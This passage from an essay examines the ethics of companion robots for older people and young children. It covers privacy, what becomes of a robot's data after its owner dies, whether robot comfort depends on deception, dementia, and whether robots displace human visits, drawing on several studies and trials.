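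Users don't always see privacy as the main problem. The five women who had a talking robot for 18 months had some concerns about its camera and voice recognition, but slow or irrelevant replies bothered them more, and four wanted to keep using it. In the hotel study by Nakanishi's team, guests' privacy concerns did not differ significantly between a robot and a speaker.

A chatbot's records can be just as intimate as a robot's. The main difference is that a robot with a camera and microphone may also record visitors and care workers without their consent. Some AI toys have listened to nearby conversations whenever the toys were switched on. If people gradually confide more in a robot than in a chatbot, as Kian's students did, the robot's records will be more sensitive.

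### What happens to the data when the owner dies?

Many owners of companion robots are in their eighties, so a robot will often outlive its user. Sweatman (2026) asked in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* what should then happen to the "secrets and personal data" the robot holds. "We don't know the answers," said Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary who is studying the question with older people.

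The law offers limited protection after a user dies. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) notes that the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, does not cover dead people's data. Gad's assurance that users can ask for deletion is also of little use by then. A daughter might want to keep her mother's conversations with a robot, even though the mother might not have wanted anyone to hear what she said about her daughter.

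Someone could also use the recordings to build a chatbot that imitates the dead person. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* argues that permission to read a diary does not cover generating new statements from it, and the same reasoning would apply to a robot's records. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) reports a survey of 2,749 people in Japan on what should happen to their data after death. Many wanted it deleted, and only about 20% would allow commercial use, even if they were paid while alive.

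Chatbots and smart speakers raise the same problem of what happens to a user's data after death. It may be easier to overlook with a robot, because relatives clearing a house could give the machine away or return it to the company without thinking about what it has stored. When new users set up the device, makers could ask them whether their data should be deleted when they die or passed to a named heir.

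### Does the comfort depend on a false belief?

*In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that giving older people robots as companions is unethical because it is akin to deception. A companion is valuable partly because it cares about you, and a robot does not care about anyone. On this view, a person who feels befriended by a robot is mistaken, and comfort based on that mistake is not a real benefit.

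It is reasonable to think that comfort can be worth less when it rests on a mistake. Suppose a widow gets a loving letter every week that she believes is from her son, but he has died and a neighbour writes the letters. She is happier than she would be if she knew, but she does not have the contact with her son that she thinks she has.

The weaker step is the claim that a robot can comfort people only if they are mistaken about what it is. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt like "a dummy" when he first talked to it, but that "it's like you have somebody living with you". He knows that ElliQ is a machine, and the resident in Auckland who could not help loving Paro knew that Paro was one too. People can cry at a film without believing that the characters exist, and a robot might comfort them in a similar way.

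However, people who know that a robot is a machine can still hold false beliefs about it. Gad says that ElliQ's movements let users know it is paying attention. Someone might conclude that it would notice if they fell, although its website warns that it is not an emergency alert system. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* suggests that highly attached users may trust and rely on a robot too much. Overestimating a robot's abilities could do them more harm than a vague feeling that it is fond of them.

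Sparrow and Sparrow have a second objection, which does not depend on deception. People and animals have needs of their own, so they make unexpected and often inconvenient demands on us, and this is part of what makes a relationship rewarding. Makers advertise robots as less demanding than pets, and an owner can switch them off. Sparrow and Sparrow conclude that something entirely under our control cannot be a friend. The students who lived with Eilik similarly complained that they missed effort from both sides. But this is an argument against calling a robot a friend, and a person can enjoy its company without calling it one.

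Their prediction about boredom has held up less well. In 2006 they wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but some people have since used a robot for years.

The same objection applies to chatbots, perhaps more strongly. A chatbot can falsely tell a user that it missed her, whereas Paro makes no claims. But a robot's gaze and movement may suggest attention in a way that text does not.

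### Dementia and early childhood

The reply that users know the robot is a machine is weak for people with dementia. A resident may take Paro for a living seal, or understand that it is a machine and forget by the next day. Defenders have to argue instead that feeling calm or pleased is good for a person whatever she believes. This argument is persuasive for an hour of pleasure or relief from distress. Few people, for example, would take a doll away from a contented resident because she thinks it is a baby.

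It is less persuasive if relatives or managers treat the robot as proof that she has company. Staff also have to decide what to say when a resident asks whether the seal is alive. The people who introduce a robot sometimes do more to create a false belief than the robot does. In the amended LOVOT trial in Fuzhou, a health worker tells some participants that the robot remembers them. Whether this is deceptive depends on what LOVOT stores and what participants think remembering means.

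A plush toy may avoid some of these problems. In the Queensland trial, residents' mood overall was not significantly worse with a switched-off Paro than with a working one. A resident could still mistake a plush toy for an animal, but the toy would not be designed to respond as if it knew her.

Young children may not know what a robot is either. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that children are more sceptical than adults assume, but more willing to believe in a strange new thing when they meet it in real life and it makes them happy. A friendly robot meets both conditions. *The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) includes deception among the ethical problems of using robots to look after children.

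A company writes the feelings that a robot expresses, whereas children who say a teddy bear is lonely have made up that feeling themselves, so nobody accuses the bear's maker of deception. Parents can explain that a robot is not alive, as some of Yang's participants advised, but a three-year-old may not understand. The case against deception is therefore strongest for robots that say "I love you" to small children, and much weaker for robots that only play.

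### Do robots take the place of visits?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has long warned that people who accept robots as company for the lonely may feel less obliged to provide that company themselves. Sharkey and Sharkey worry about the psychological effects on children if robots take over part of a parent's or carer's role. A son who can check on his mother through a robot may also be less inclined to visit her.

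Sparrow and Sparrow argue that a care home could use robots to give residents something extra or to manage with fewer staff. They expect homes to cut staff, because wages made up 75% to 80% of operating costs in high-care homes in Australia. Residents could lose a lot of human contact even if robots did only the cleaning, since a cleaner may be one of the few people a resident talks to all week.

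*The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care* replies that this is a slippery-slope argument and that critics should also consider what could stop the slide, such as minimum staffing rules. The reply is sound but incomplete. Such rules protect residents only where they exist and someone enforces them, and they do nothing to keep families visiting.

Some robots bring people together. Paro gave care-home residents something to talk about, and students showed Eilik to their friends. ElliQ lets relatives send messages and make video calls, and Niemiec uses it to play bingo online with hundreds of other older people. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland, has met new people since she got hers, according to AARP. These examples show that a robot can add to human contact, but not whether it usually does.

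The trial by Meng and colleagues provides the best evidence for the opposite concern. Over eight weeks, parents' ratings of their children's motivation to be with other people fell from 35.1 to 30.2 among children who kept the robot and rose from 32.8 to 41.2 among children who lost it. Children without the robot also improved on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, from 13.8 to 16.6 out of 28, while those who kept it stayed at about 13. One mother said that when guests came, her son still went off to a corner to play with the robot.

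These differences are surprisingly large for eight weeks. Parents knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their ratings, though it is less likely to have affected the eye test. Eleven of the 18 parents in the group without the robot said they had started doing more with their children, such as reading or playing outside. These activities may have helped more than the robot's absence did, but critics would also predict this change, since parents may do less when a robot keeps a child busy. Meng and colleagues did not record how the children spent their time, and they treat the idea that robots displace human contact as a hypothesis.

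The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo is the closest thing to a direct test in older people, and the robot made no clear difference to their contact with friends and relatives. But the trial lasted four weeks, which is too short for a family to get into the habit of visiting less. The evidence on chatbots is more worrying, because people in the large French trial who talked to one every day spent less time with friends and family. A smart speaker could reduce visits, or it could help people keep in touch through calls.

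No study seems to have counted visits from relatives or hours of staff contact for a year or more before and after a robot arrived. Care homes could do this cheaply from visitor books and staff rotas, using similar homes without robots for comparison.

Public agencies face a similar choice when they spend money to reduce loneliness. If an hour of a paid visitor's time costs $30, the two-year price of an ElliQ would buy about 40 hours, or 23 minutes a week. People would differ on whether they preferred the visitor or a robot that is there all day.
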